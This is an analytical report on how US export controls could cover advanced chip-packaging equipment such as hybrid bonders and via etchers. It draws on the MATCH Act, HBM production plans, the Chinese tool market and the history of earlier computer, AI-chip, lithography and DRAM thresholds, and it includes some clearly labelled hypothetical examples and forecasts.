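By July, members of Congress were trying to add the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described his approval as the last one needed. Faisal also gave allies' deadline as 150 days, as in the original bill, rather than the 240 days in later versions, so the negotiated text may differ from June's in other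 ways too.

Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). House Republicans then published the defence bill. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill would cap certain chip shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The article did not mention chipmaking equipment, but it is short, so the omission doesn't show whether the MATCH Act is in the bill. Congress had not yet enacted the bill, and existing BIS rules still applied.

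### Why a regulator might name types

The main advantage of naming the type of tool is that a maker can't avoid the rule by making a slightly worse machine. With a 3-micrometre threshold for bonders, a maker could sell a 3.1-micrometre bonder, and with a 10:1 threshold for etchers, it could sell a 9:1 etcher. To escape a rule that names hybrid bonders, a maker would have to stop selling machines that do hybrid bonding or persuade officials that its machine does something else.

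Factories can often make up for mediocre machines by buying more etchers or redesigning the pads. A rule that names the type of tool covers these machines from the start, whereas a threshold based on the best equipment misses them.

Naming the type of tool also makes classification easier. A compliance officer can usually tell from a brochure that a machine is a hybrid bonder, without asking whether its accuracy figure applies to each axis or to the worst corner. Hanwha, for example, has published no accuracy figure for its hybrid bonder, so an outsider can't tell which side of a threshold it falls on but can tell what type of tool it is.

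The rule would also cover machines that could be upgraded after sale. If Orrin shipped its hypothetical D4 with the accuracy limited to 5 micrometres, the machine would still need a licence. BIS would not have to rely on noticing a later upgrade, such as a software key, a new camera or a better stage.

### Why naming types meets resistance

A type of tool usually includes machines that do ordinary work, which is why BIS withdrew its entry for cobalt deposition machines in 2023. Less than three years later, the MATCH Act named all cobalt deposition equipment, regardless of performance.

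A rule that names a type of tool can cover a lot of trade, as immersion lithography shows. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the Dutch company's sales are at risk. About a fifth of ASML's revenue comes from China. The Dutch prime minister and trade minister promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and the European trade commissioner objected to controls that one ally imposes on another.

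The type names are only partly to blame for this. The substitute dropped them in April, but the Dutch government was still protesting in November, when *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government considered the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. The Dutch complaint is largely about who decides, so a precise technical threshold imposed by Washington would raise it too, though such a threshold would probably put fewer sales at risk.

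Naming types also shifts disputes from whether a tool meets a numerical threshold to what the tool is for. A general-purpose etcher might mostly cut motion sensors and occasionally make TSVs, and its maker would call it a sensor etcher. Both sides can test a claim about a threshold, but the maker has the best evidence of the tool's purpose.

A type written into a statute is also hard to remove. As introduced, the MATCH Act let agencies drop items they had identified in 3B001, 3B002 or 3B993, but not the four groups named in the Act. If one of those names proved too broad, exporters would have to wait for Congress to amend the law or for the Act to expire after five years.

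### A rule on "all hybrid bonders"

Naming the type of tool works better for hybrid bonding than for most packaging processes, because the name already implies something about performance. Factories use hybrid bonding mainly for connections about 10 micrometres apart or less, which ordinary bonders can't align well. A rule covering all thermocompression bonders would be much less selective. It would cover the machines that stack today's HBM, but also one that its maker sells for power semiconductors. A rule covering all die bonders would also include the ordinary machines that place up to 10,000 dies an hour in everyday packages.

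A rule on hybrid bonders would cover Besi's 100-nanometre machine, as well as Hanwha's machine and probably ASMPT's LITHOBOLT, neither of which has a published accuracy. It would also cover EV Group's wafer-to-wafer machine, which the 3-micrometre trial entry for die bonders missed. But it would leave out every thermocompression bonder, including Hanmi's machine for HBM4, so a government that wanted to slow HBM production now would need another entry for those. The rule would also cover bonders bought for image sensors and other consumer products, and its cost would depend largely on how many of those there are.

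The term "hybrid bonder" also leaves room for argument. The maker of a die-to-wafer machine could say that the machine only places dies, because the copper joins later in an oven. A closely related process, fusion bonding, joins insulators without copper pads. The same wafer bonder can do hybrid or fusion bonding, depending on which wafers the operator loads. A maker could therefore sell the machine for fusion bonding and leave the customer to supply wafers with copper pads.

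An invented entry could deal with most of this:

"Equipment designed for, or capable of, permanently joining one die or wafer to another by direct contact between facing insulator surfaces that contain metal pads, without solder or adhesive, regardless of its placement accuracy or whether it heats the joint."

The phrase about heating covers machines whose makers leave that step to an oven. "Permanently" and "without adhesive" exclude temporary bonders. "Capable of" brings in fusion bonders that can also handle copper, but it also covers those whose owners will never load a wafer with copper, and perhaps a laboratory machine with clean enough surfaces. The drafter could exclude hand-loaded laboratory tools by requiring the machine to accept a standard wafer carrier. Because that is a design feature, the entry would still contain no accuracy figure that makers could deliberately fall short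 of to avoid control.

A buyer might also import the stage, cameras and plasma chamber separately and assemble the bonder in China. The MATCH Act covers components as well as whole machines, and its later versions direct agencies to consider components such as optics, lasers and certain radio-frequency generators. Because those parts go into many kinds of equipment, naming them as types would restrict far more trade than naming hybrid bonders. A narrower phrase, such as "specially designed for" the bonder, would suit parts better.

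### Why a list of models would fail

The most specific rule would name each machine, such as "the Orrin D4". This rule would be very easy to apply until Orrin changed the name. Orrin could change the loader, call the result the D5 and ship it without a licence until BIS amended the list. Orrin wouldn't need to lower the machine's accuracy, as it would to avoid a threshold.

A list of named models suits packaging equipment particularly badly. Hanmi adapts its bonders to each customer, so machines with the same model name can differ in important ways. A list that named Besi's bonder might also not cover Kinex, the system that Applied Materials developed with Besi. A new manufacturer's first machine would always be missing, which is a serious gap when Chinese firms are entering the market.

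The original MATCH Act shows how much a list of names must cover to be effective. It names certain Chinese companies as buyers, then adds their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, along with firms that have joint ventures or research agreements with them. A list of bonders would need similar additions for successor models and for machines with "substantially the same" function. Someone would then have to define that function by a type of tool or a set of measurements.

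Model names are still useful as examples. BIS could define hybrid bonders by type and publish an incomplete list of machines it considers covered, labeled as such. A clerk with an order for a D4 would see immediately that it is covered, and Orrin would gain nothing by renaming the machine because the definition would still apply.

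## Which mainstream products use the same tools?

Manufacturers use some advanced packaging tools mostly for ordinary products and others mostly for AI. They have used hybrid bonding to make image sensors since 2016, but makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still join their dies with solder.

### Where precise bonding is already ordinary

Sony brought hybrid bonding to a mass-market product in 2016 with a camera sensor for Samsung's Galaxy S7 phone. Copper pads join a wafer of light-detecting pixels to a wafer of processing circuits. Chipworks, which took the sensor apart, measured a pad pitch of 6 micrometres under the pixels and 14 micrometres at the edges.

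Flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, came next. The Chinese company YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two. It began volume production of a 64-layer version in 2019, and Kioxia and Western Digital announced a similar design in 2023.

Processors followed in 2022, when AMD began selling server and desktop chips with an extra die of cache (small, fast memory) bonded on top. TSMC bonds the dies at a pitch of 9 micrometres. Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processor of 2023 instead uses thermocompression to join several small dies to a silicon base through solder bumps.

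| Product | On sale or in volume since | Bonding method | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony camera sensor | 2016 | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid | 6 µm under the pixels |
| YMTC 64-layer flash | 2019 | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid | Roughly 1 µm |
| AMD processors with stacked cache | 2022 | Die-to-wafer hybrid | 9 µm |
| Intel Meteor Lake laptop processor | 2023 | Die-to-wafer thermocompression | 36 µm |
| HBM4 | 2026 | Thermocompression or mass reflow | About 30 µm |

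The sensor and flash lines use machines that align whole wafers. These products have only two layers, so the loss from bad dies is tolerable. If nine dies in ten work on each wafer, 81% of two-layer devices will work, compared with 28% of twelve-layer stacks. The use of hybrid bonders in camera factories therefore isn't evidence that the machines for stacking tested memory dies are common. AMD's cache is a better precedent, because TSMC places those dies one at a time.

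AI use of these tools is hard to separate from other uses. AMD's MI300 AI accelerators, on sale since December 2023, also use TSMC's die-to-wafer hybrid bonding. The process that adds extra cache to a gaming processor can attach computing dies to an AI chip, and nothing in the bonder's specification distinguishes the two jobs.

Meteor Lake creates a similar problem for thermocompression, because its 36-micrometre pitch is close to that of HBM. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* puts SK hynix's current HBM bump pitch at 30 micrometres, well above the 18 that the company gives as the limit of its reflow method. If pads are half as wide as the pitch, a 5-micrometre placement error leaves 67% of the contact at a 30-micrometre pitch and 44% at 18. Ordinary bonders are therefore closer to being usable for today's HBM than the 18-micrometre figure suggests, at least in alignment.

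### What HBM makers use now and plan next

*SK海力士披露下一代HBM内存先进封装技术，引入英特尔EMIB* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports SK hynix's comparison of its own mass reflow with the film method that Samsung and Micron use. According to SK hynix, mass reflow speeds up production and traps less heat, but thin dies warp more easily and the resin may not fill every gap.

Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. By August 2026, Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK hynix's American arm, had said that hybrid bonding would not be ready even for the next version, HBM4E. SK hynix would therefore adopt it in HBM5 at the earliest.

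SK hynix is still preparing to use hybrid bonding. Zafar (2026), in *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade*, mentions an April report that the company had verified a twelve-die stack made this way. Tom's Hardware reports that industry sources claimed in March that the company had placed its first order for a mass-production system. The order, worth about $15 million, was for one line of linked Applied Materials and Besi tools, which is enough to develop a process but not to supply the AI industry.

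SK hynix's near-term plans are more cautious. 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스, 美 핫칩스서 차세대 HBM 기술 맞대결*, reported that the company used mass reflow for its twelve-die HBM4E samples and is considering both methods for stacks of sixteen or more. Two weeks later, 권 (2026), in *“HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK*, reported that it had presented hybrid bonding as the key technology for stacks of twenty or more.

Zafar, citing ZDNet Korea, says that Nvidia and other large buyers have delayed their demand for such tall stacks, and that HBM4E may stay at twelve dies. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, likewise reports that the near-term case for hybrid bonding has weakened at Samsung and SK Hynix, though its long-term relevance has not.

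### How a taller stack keeps solder in use

JEDEC raised its stack height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4. Solder joints take up some of that height because they leave gaps between dies. Hybrid bonding closes the gaps, so a stack of the same height can contain thicker dies, which are easier to handle and conduct heat better.

The table shows the average thickness left for each die, including the base die. It assumes gaps of 10 micrometres for solder and none for hybrid bonding. The industry has reportedly discussed the limits above 775 micrometres.

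| Height limit | 16 memory dies, solder | 20 memory dies, solder | 20 memory dies, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 µm | 33 µm | 25 µm | 34 µm |
| 775 µm | 36 µm | 27 µm | 37 µm |
| 825 µm | 39 µm | 30 µm | 39 µm |
| 900 µm | 44 µm | 33 µm | 43 µm |
| 1,000 µm | 49 µm | 38 µm | 48 µm |

With a height limit of 775 micrometres, going from sixteen to twenty soldered dies would cut the average die thickness from 36 micrometres to 27. Hybrid bonding would bring it back up to 37. Raising the limit to 1,000 micrometres would have about the same effect, allowing 38, without a new bonder. The assumed gap between dies is large for the newest stacks, but the result is in line with SK hynix's claim, reported by IT之家, that hybrid bonding allows dies 24% thicker than mass reflow.

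It is uncertain how far JEDEC will raise the height limit for memory stacks. Zafar reports that in March it was considering 825 to 900 micrometres for HBM4, and that the limit for HBM5 could rise to 1,000. Lee gave a physical reason for stopping at 775, the thickness of a standard logic wafer. Before a cold plate goes on the package, a grinder levels the processor and the memory stacks together. A taller stack would stick out above the processor, so a further increase would require changes to the rest of the package.

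Hybrid bonding also removes heat better, but here too HBM makers have an alternative. SK hynix says hybrid bonding lowers a stack's thermal resistance by 35%. It claims a reduction of more than 30% from cooling blocks it is developing, which sit near the hottest part of the stack. According to Tom's Hardware, the blocks can't go into any generation already in design, so they will not help soon.

The reason for hybrid bonding that is hardest to avoid is the number of connections. According to Zafar, HBM5E will need hybrid bonding because it will have so many more connections. Changing the height would not help, because the connections have to fit within the area of the die.

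A threshold written for hybrid bonders would therefore miss volume production of HBM until around HBM5, or later if JEDEC raises the limit again.

### Who is buying the bonders

Yole Group, a French market research firm, expects sales of all back-end equipment to reach $9.5 billion in 2026 and then grow by 6.3% a year until 2031, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AI reshapes back-end equipment*. That would bring sales to about $12.9 billion in 2031. The year before, Yole forecast 2030 sales of $936 million for thermocompression bonders and $397 million for hybrid bonders. The growth rates in that forecast implied 2025 sales of about $540 million and $150 million, respectively.

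Neither forecast gives the share going to AI products, so the best evidence comes from the companies that sell the machines. Besi's count of hybrid bonders ordered since 2021 has grown as follows.

| Date | Hybrid bonders ordered to date | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | More than 100 | Not given |
| December 2025 | More than 150 | 18 |
| September 2026 | More than 215 | 23 |

Customers ordered about 50 machines in the first fifteen months and about 65 in the next nine, so the monthly order rate roughly doubled. Some of these machines will not yet have reached a factory. The figures come from Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q3-24 Results* (2024) and *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), and from Sean's *What Does Besi Do?* (2026).

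Even so, Besi, the most prominent maker of die-to-wafer hybrid bonders, has sold at most a few hundred of them. Thirty, a fifth of the total at the end of 2025, are in six production lines at one logic customer that Besi doesn't name. A regulator could track so few machines individually.

Orders in the third quarter of 2026 came from makers of logic chips, memory and co-packaged optics (optical links built into a chip's package). Sean quotes Besi saying that a leading memory customer had ordered both hybrid and thermocompression bonding machines to develop current and future HBM. Development orders don't show that the customer has changed its production method. Suppliers also tend to forecast adoption too early. Besi told investors in February that customer plans pointed to hybrid bonding in HBM4 and HBM4E, but SK hynix has since ruled that out for its own products.

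AI applications accounted for about half of Besi's orders in 2025. That figure covers every machine Besi sells, including ordinary die bonders, and the share for hybrid bonders alone could be higher. The share also depends on what a regulator counts as AI. Including optical links for data centres, which carry AI traffic but do no computing, would give a larger share than counting only processors and HBM.

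Even during an AI boom, some thermocompression machines are also bought to make CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers and servers. The brokerage report *电子行业ASMPT 26Q3跟踪报告* (鄢, 谌 and colleagues, 2026) states that ASMPT's thermocompression orders reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. They included machines for placing large dies on substrates for AI data centres and a repeat order from a leading chipmaker for advanced CPUs. Some HBM customers had meanwhile delayed investment.

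Hanmi, which sells mainly to HBM makers, has warned that orders could exceed supply from 2027, according to *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, since fear of a shortage leads customers to order early. But it is also spending money to expand its output, which suggests that it believes the warning.

### What Chinese toolmakers sell

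Chinese companies now offer tools for most of the relevant packaging steps, though few have shown use in volume production. *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (2026), from the South Korean newspaper ETNews, surveyed three of these companies in September. NAURA is China's largest equipment maker, AMEC is its leading maker of etchers, and Hwatsing specialises in polishing machines.

| Company | Tool | Status in September 2026 |
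|---|---|---|
| NAURA | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Launched |
| NAURA | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Launched; first customer use beginning |
| NAURA | Electroplater for through-silicon vias | Launched in 2026 |
| AMEC | Etcher for through-silicon vias | Established product |
| AMEC | Plasma dicing machine | Trial at a major Chinese customer |
| AMEC | Deposition tool for the metal under bumps | In development |
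| Hwatsing | Polisher | Supplied to a Chinese HBM production line |
| Hwatsing | Thinning machine for advanced memory | First machine shipped in the first half of 2026 |

The etcher and the polisher are the most mature. These companies developed both from machines they already made for the front end of chip production, where US controls gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy local equipment. Within five years, AMEC aims to cover at least 70% of the equipment types needed for advanced packaging, partly by acquiring other companies.

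The list is weakest on bonders. NAURA's statement about its die-to-wafer machine comes from its own half-year report, and "customer use" could mean one machine on trial. The list includes no thermocompression bonder, which a Chinese memory maker would need in order to copy Samsung's or Micron's methods. Under the MATCH Act's comparison with Chinese production, officials would probably find today that China doesn't make a comparable die-to-wafer hybrid bonder in high volume, but it would be harder for them to find the same for via etchers.

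Demand in China is growing faster than this supply. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reports that the push has spread from the country's largest packaging companies to specialist firms and start-ups, increasingly for AI. Many of them still buy tools abroad. In February, Besi reported a significant increase in demand from Chinese subcontractors as the country built its AI infrastructure. A US or Dutch control on bonders would therefore take effect while Chinese buyers still depend on imports, and it would give NAURA a larger home market.

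### What a threshold would catch, by type of tool

None of the companies publishes sales by final product, so the judgements below are based on who is known to buy each tool and on how the products are made. The thresholds are the trial figures for bonders and BIS's existing values for etchers.

| Tool and threshold | What it would mainly catch in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonder, 3 µm or better | AI packaging, with a sizeable share for CPUs |
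| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Split between AI chips, other processors and optics; almost no HBM production |
| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Image sensors and flash memory |
| Via etcher, 10:1 or better | Split, probably more AI than other uses |
| Grinder for wafers thinner than 100 µm | Other production |

The argument that thermocompression bonders are used mainly for AI depends on counting HBM and large AI packages together. If HBM makers keep delaying investment while CPU makers place repeat orders, the balance could shift away from AI within a year or two.

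Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders are the most likely to change category. If memory makers use them for HBM5, a single production line could need dozens, as Samsung's planned line of about 50 suggests, and the same threshold would then cover mostly AI packaging. SK hynix also hopes to eventually stack HBM directly on the accelerator, which would need even finer connections.

Controlling wafer-to-wafer bonders carries the greatest risk of restricting ordinary trade. A rule that included them would immediately affect phone cameras and data storage, while giving some control over a method that HBM makers might use later.

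Via etchers are harder to judge. An AI chip with eight twelve-die HBM stacks contains about a hundred dies with through-silicon vias, so HBM uses a lot of etching capacity. But interposers, processors with stacked cache, and some sensors also need vias. According to Silicon Almanac, imec's reference via is 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep, which is exactly BIS's threshold depth-to-width ratio of 10:1. The threshold therefore describes standard via technology and has no particular connection to AI.

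A thickness threshold for grinders would be the least selective of all. Flash memory packages also stack many thinned dies, and the Japanese manufacturer DISCO has tested silicon ground to 10 micrometres or less, far thinner than any die in HBM4. Even a 40-micrometre limit would cover good grinders regardless of what they are used to make.

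## How have earlier technical thresholds aged, and how are they updated?

A threshold for bonders would have to keep working as the machines improved. US regulators have set numerical limits on computers, AI chips, lithography machines and DRAM, and have had to revise all four. Ordinary products overtook the computer limits, so the rules began to cover goods that nobody meant to control. Nvidia avoided the AI-chip limit by designing a product just below it. Regulators can respond to ordinary progress by changing the number, but when a company designs around a limit, they usually need to measure something else, because the company can often design around the new number too.

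### Computers that outgrew the limit

In the 1990s the United States controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits for Congress. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the later rows of the table apply to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

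| Date | Computers above this level needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit roughly doubled annually over these ten years. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines were faster than the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China. Even the slowest new desktops ran at thirty times the speed that required a licence in 1992.

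Congress required the president to justify each increase in the limit with evidence on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. Its audit agency, GAO, repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that officials set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer that the industry expected to be widely available by early 2001. Meanwhile, users had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective, because a buyer could link many uncontrolled ones.

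Upgrades were also a problem, because a seller could ship a computer with one processor and three empty sockets, and the buyer could fill the sockets later. GAO recorded a proposal to rate such a machine as if every socket were full, which is the same remedy as classifying a bonder as if every option were fitted.

Officials could also raise the limit too early. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 relied on an industry forecast that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be common. The president's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that by May only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them, and that some had no plans to do so. The old limit was not restricting much trade either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

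GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also judged the previous year's increase to 85,000 MTOPS inadequately justified. In 1998, two years after the civilian limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, a GAO statement to Congress, also titled *Export Controls*, suggested that countries such as China still could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

The State Department replied in 2002 that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control, regardless of what was on sale. A few months earlier, the Defense Department had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer, and GAO's experts thought clusters were harder to run than to build. So the limit probably still had some effect, by pushing buyers towards less convenient machines.

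Clustering would also get around a throughput limit for bonders, but not an accuracy limit. Ten bonders accurate to 5 micrometres place more dies than one bonder does, but no more accurately.

The unit of measurement, MTOPS, had aged as well. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which governments coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added the formula to US rules the following April. The new formula counts additions and multiplications of high-precision numbers and gives extra weight to vector processors,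 which apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops". Officials had not documented their steps, so GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why they chose that value over the others they considered. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department argued that computers last only three to six years, so many of those machines were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government might still have military uses elsewhere.

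### An interconnect limit that lasted about a year

In October 2022 BIS restricted AI chips that met both of two thresholds. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives them as 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and a transfer rate of 600 GB/s. The transfer rate is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once. A maker could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold.

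Nvidia kept the processor and slowed the link. A month after the rule, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese sellers were advertising the A800. It appeared to match the A100 except that its link ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* quotes Nvidia's statement that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia then slowed the link of its faster H100 by about half and sold the result as the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* gives the new speed as around 300 GB/s and names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users.

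The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained that it had learned of uncontrolled chips that were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. In October 2023 BIS (2023) replaced the old paragraphs with simpler ones, which took effect in November and dropped the interconnect condition that Nvidia had designed around. The new paragraphs use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and performance density, which divides the result by chip area. The main threshold is 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so BIS kept its old value for processing.

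Every condition joined to another by "and" gives a maker one more way to avoid the control. BIS's entry for TSV etchers has three such conditions, and a maker could escape it by slowing an etcher from 7.1 micrometres a minute to 6.9, which would hardly affect the buyer. An added condition is safer when the buyer cannot do without the feature. A maker could escape the trial entry for bonders by removing the loader that accepts standard wafer carriers, but a factory would then have to load every wafer by hand, a much greater sacrifice than a slightly slower etch.

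BIS's informal warning signs also became outdated. In 2023 it told chip factories to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 it had found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance threshold. A designer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a controlled product. BIS concluded that controls work better when they rely on facts a factory can check itself, such as the production process, than when they rely on a customer's performance figures.

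### Lithography machines just outside the line

The Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September 2023. It set the threshold at an overlay of 1.5 nanometres, measured between two layers printed by the same machine. The NXT:2000i was more accurate than that and needed a licence, but the older NXT:1980i, with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres, did not.

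ASML had introduced the 1980i years before the rule, so it had not designed the machine to avoid it. But Chinese factories could still buy the 1980i and use it to make advanced chips through multipatterning, which builds up one fine layer from several coarser exposures. A tenth of a nanometre made little difference to what a skilled factory could do with the machine. In October 2023 BIS extended the US control to an overlay of 2.4 nanometres. The Netherlands brought the 1980i and the related 1970i under its own licensing in September 2024.

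Factories can also improve overlay without changing the lithography machine. Separate equipment can measure the shape of a wafer before exposure, or the alignment of the pattern afterwards, and send corrections to the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security added both types of equipment to its list in December 2024. An inspection tool could similarly improve a bonder's accuracy by measuring where each die has landed and correcting the next placement. A rule on bonder accuracy should specify whether the test includes such a tool.

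### How BIS redefined advanced DRAM

BIS restricts equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM, so it has to define "advanced". Until December 2024 it used half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory) and set the limit at 18 nanometres. Factories could get around this limit by stacking dies or arranging the memory cells more compactly, neither of which makes the lines finer.

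BIS replaced half-pitch with two tests. DRAM then counted as advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The cell-area limit is almost equivalent to the old half-pitch limit for a conventional DRAM cell, which takes up about six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch. At 18 nanometres, that is 6 × 18 × 18, or 1,944 square nanometres, which rounds to 0.0019 square micrometres. If a factory used a coarser half-pitch of 20 nanometres but fitted each cell into four squares, the cell would measure 1,600 square nanometres, so the new test would cover it although the old one did not.

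The density test accounts for stacking because BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. One die that stores 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre falls below the limit of 0.288, but a stack of two such dies reaches 0.30. BIS's account of the rule confuses the units, setting the limit in gigabits but describing density as gigabytes divided by area. A factory that followed the description literally would get a result eight times too low.

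BIS changed the definition again six weeks later, in January 2025. It raised the limit on cell area to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the limit on density to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. Both changes bring in less advanced memory. In a conventional cell, whose area is six times the square of the half-pitch, the new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres.

It also added the test of more than 3,000 TSVs per die, a number well between the counts for Samsung's HBM2 and its stacked memory for servers. When Samsung introduced HBM2 in 2016, it reported more than 5,000 TSVs in each die, over 36 times as many as in the server memory. A maker could get below 3,000 only by giving up many of the parallel connections that make HBM fast. Because the test counts TSVs per die, the same die gets the same result in a stack of four or sixteen.

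A factory falls under the definition if it meets any one of the three tests. But the 2022 rule on AI chips applied only when all its conditions were met, so Nvidia needed to miss only one to avoid it.

### Small repairs and a second tier

The December 2024 rule also corrected several entries that had never described their targets well. BIS deleted 3B001.d.11, a paragraph on deposition equipment, because its parameters did not cover the intended machines, which three neighbouring paragraphs already covered.

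Two other deposition entries, d.4 and d.12, had covered a machine only if it kept wafers in a high vacuum or an inert gas as they moved between steps. BIS removed this condition because the pressure varies between designs. Under the old wording, a machine could deposit the same film and fall outside the entry because its transfer chamber held a little more air. For similar reasons, BIS removed a condition on chamber atmosphere from an entry on growing silicon layers. These changes suggest that entries should describe what a machine achieves rather than how it is built. The carrier condition for bonders is a deliberate exception, since its purpose is to separate factory machines from laboratory ones.

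A larger change divided the list into two tiers. BIS kept in 3B001 the equipment that it considers exclusive to advanced chips or specifically designed for them. It created 3B993 for equipment that helps make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in older production. BIS decided that this second group did not warrant a countrywide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. It moved seven kinds of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including certain cleaning and annealing machines and the lithography machines with looser overlay. With only one tier, BIS would have had to either control this equipment too strictly or drop it from the list.

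The second tier also covers machines that fall just short of the first. In the table, a higher depth-to-width ratio and a shorter switching time indicate a more advanced machine.

| Equipment and measurement | 3B001 | 3B993 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint lithography: overlay | Below 1.5 nm | 1.5 to 4.0 nm |
| Certain etchers: time to switch gases | 300 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Certain etchers: separately controlled heating zones | 20 | 10 |
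| Deposition of DRAM insulators: depth-to-width ratio | Above 200:1 | Above 50:1 |

If a maker slowed its etcher's gas switching from 300 to 350 milliseconds, the etcher would move from the first tier to the second instead of leaving the list. The maker could still get it off the list by slowing the switching past 500 milliseconds, but its customers would lose more performance.

### How quickly the rules can change

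BIS can change its own list quickly. It usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal and invites comments that may lead to later changes. Companies complained that the October 2022 rules had given them too little time. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. BIS consults advisory committees that include industry experts, and it worked with them on the revised AI-chip thresholds of 2023.

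Changes that depend on other governments take longer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2009 to raise the computer limit again. The president sent Congress a report on the change in February 2011, fourteen months later.

Acting alone is faster, but it leaves countries with different limits. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, other members kept theirs at 28,000, so American companies could sell a much wider range of computers without a licence. With bonders, different limits could disadvantage either American or foreign companies, since most of the leading makers are in the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore.

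### A bonder threshold over five years

Suppose BIS adopts the 3-micrometre trial threshold for die bonders in January 2027. The table gives an invented forecast of how accurate three kinds of bonder will be. The last two columns show thresholds that would adjust automatically, one set at 30 times the error of the best hybrid bonder and the other at 60% of the error of an ordinary bonder. All values are in micrometres.

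| January | Ordinary bonder | Memory-stacking bonder | Best hybrid bonder | 30 × best hybrid | 60% of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2028 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.087 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 2029 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.076 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.066 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2031 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.057 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2032 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

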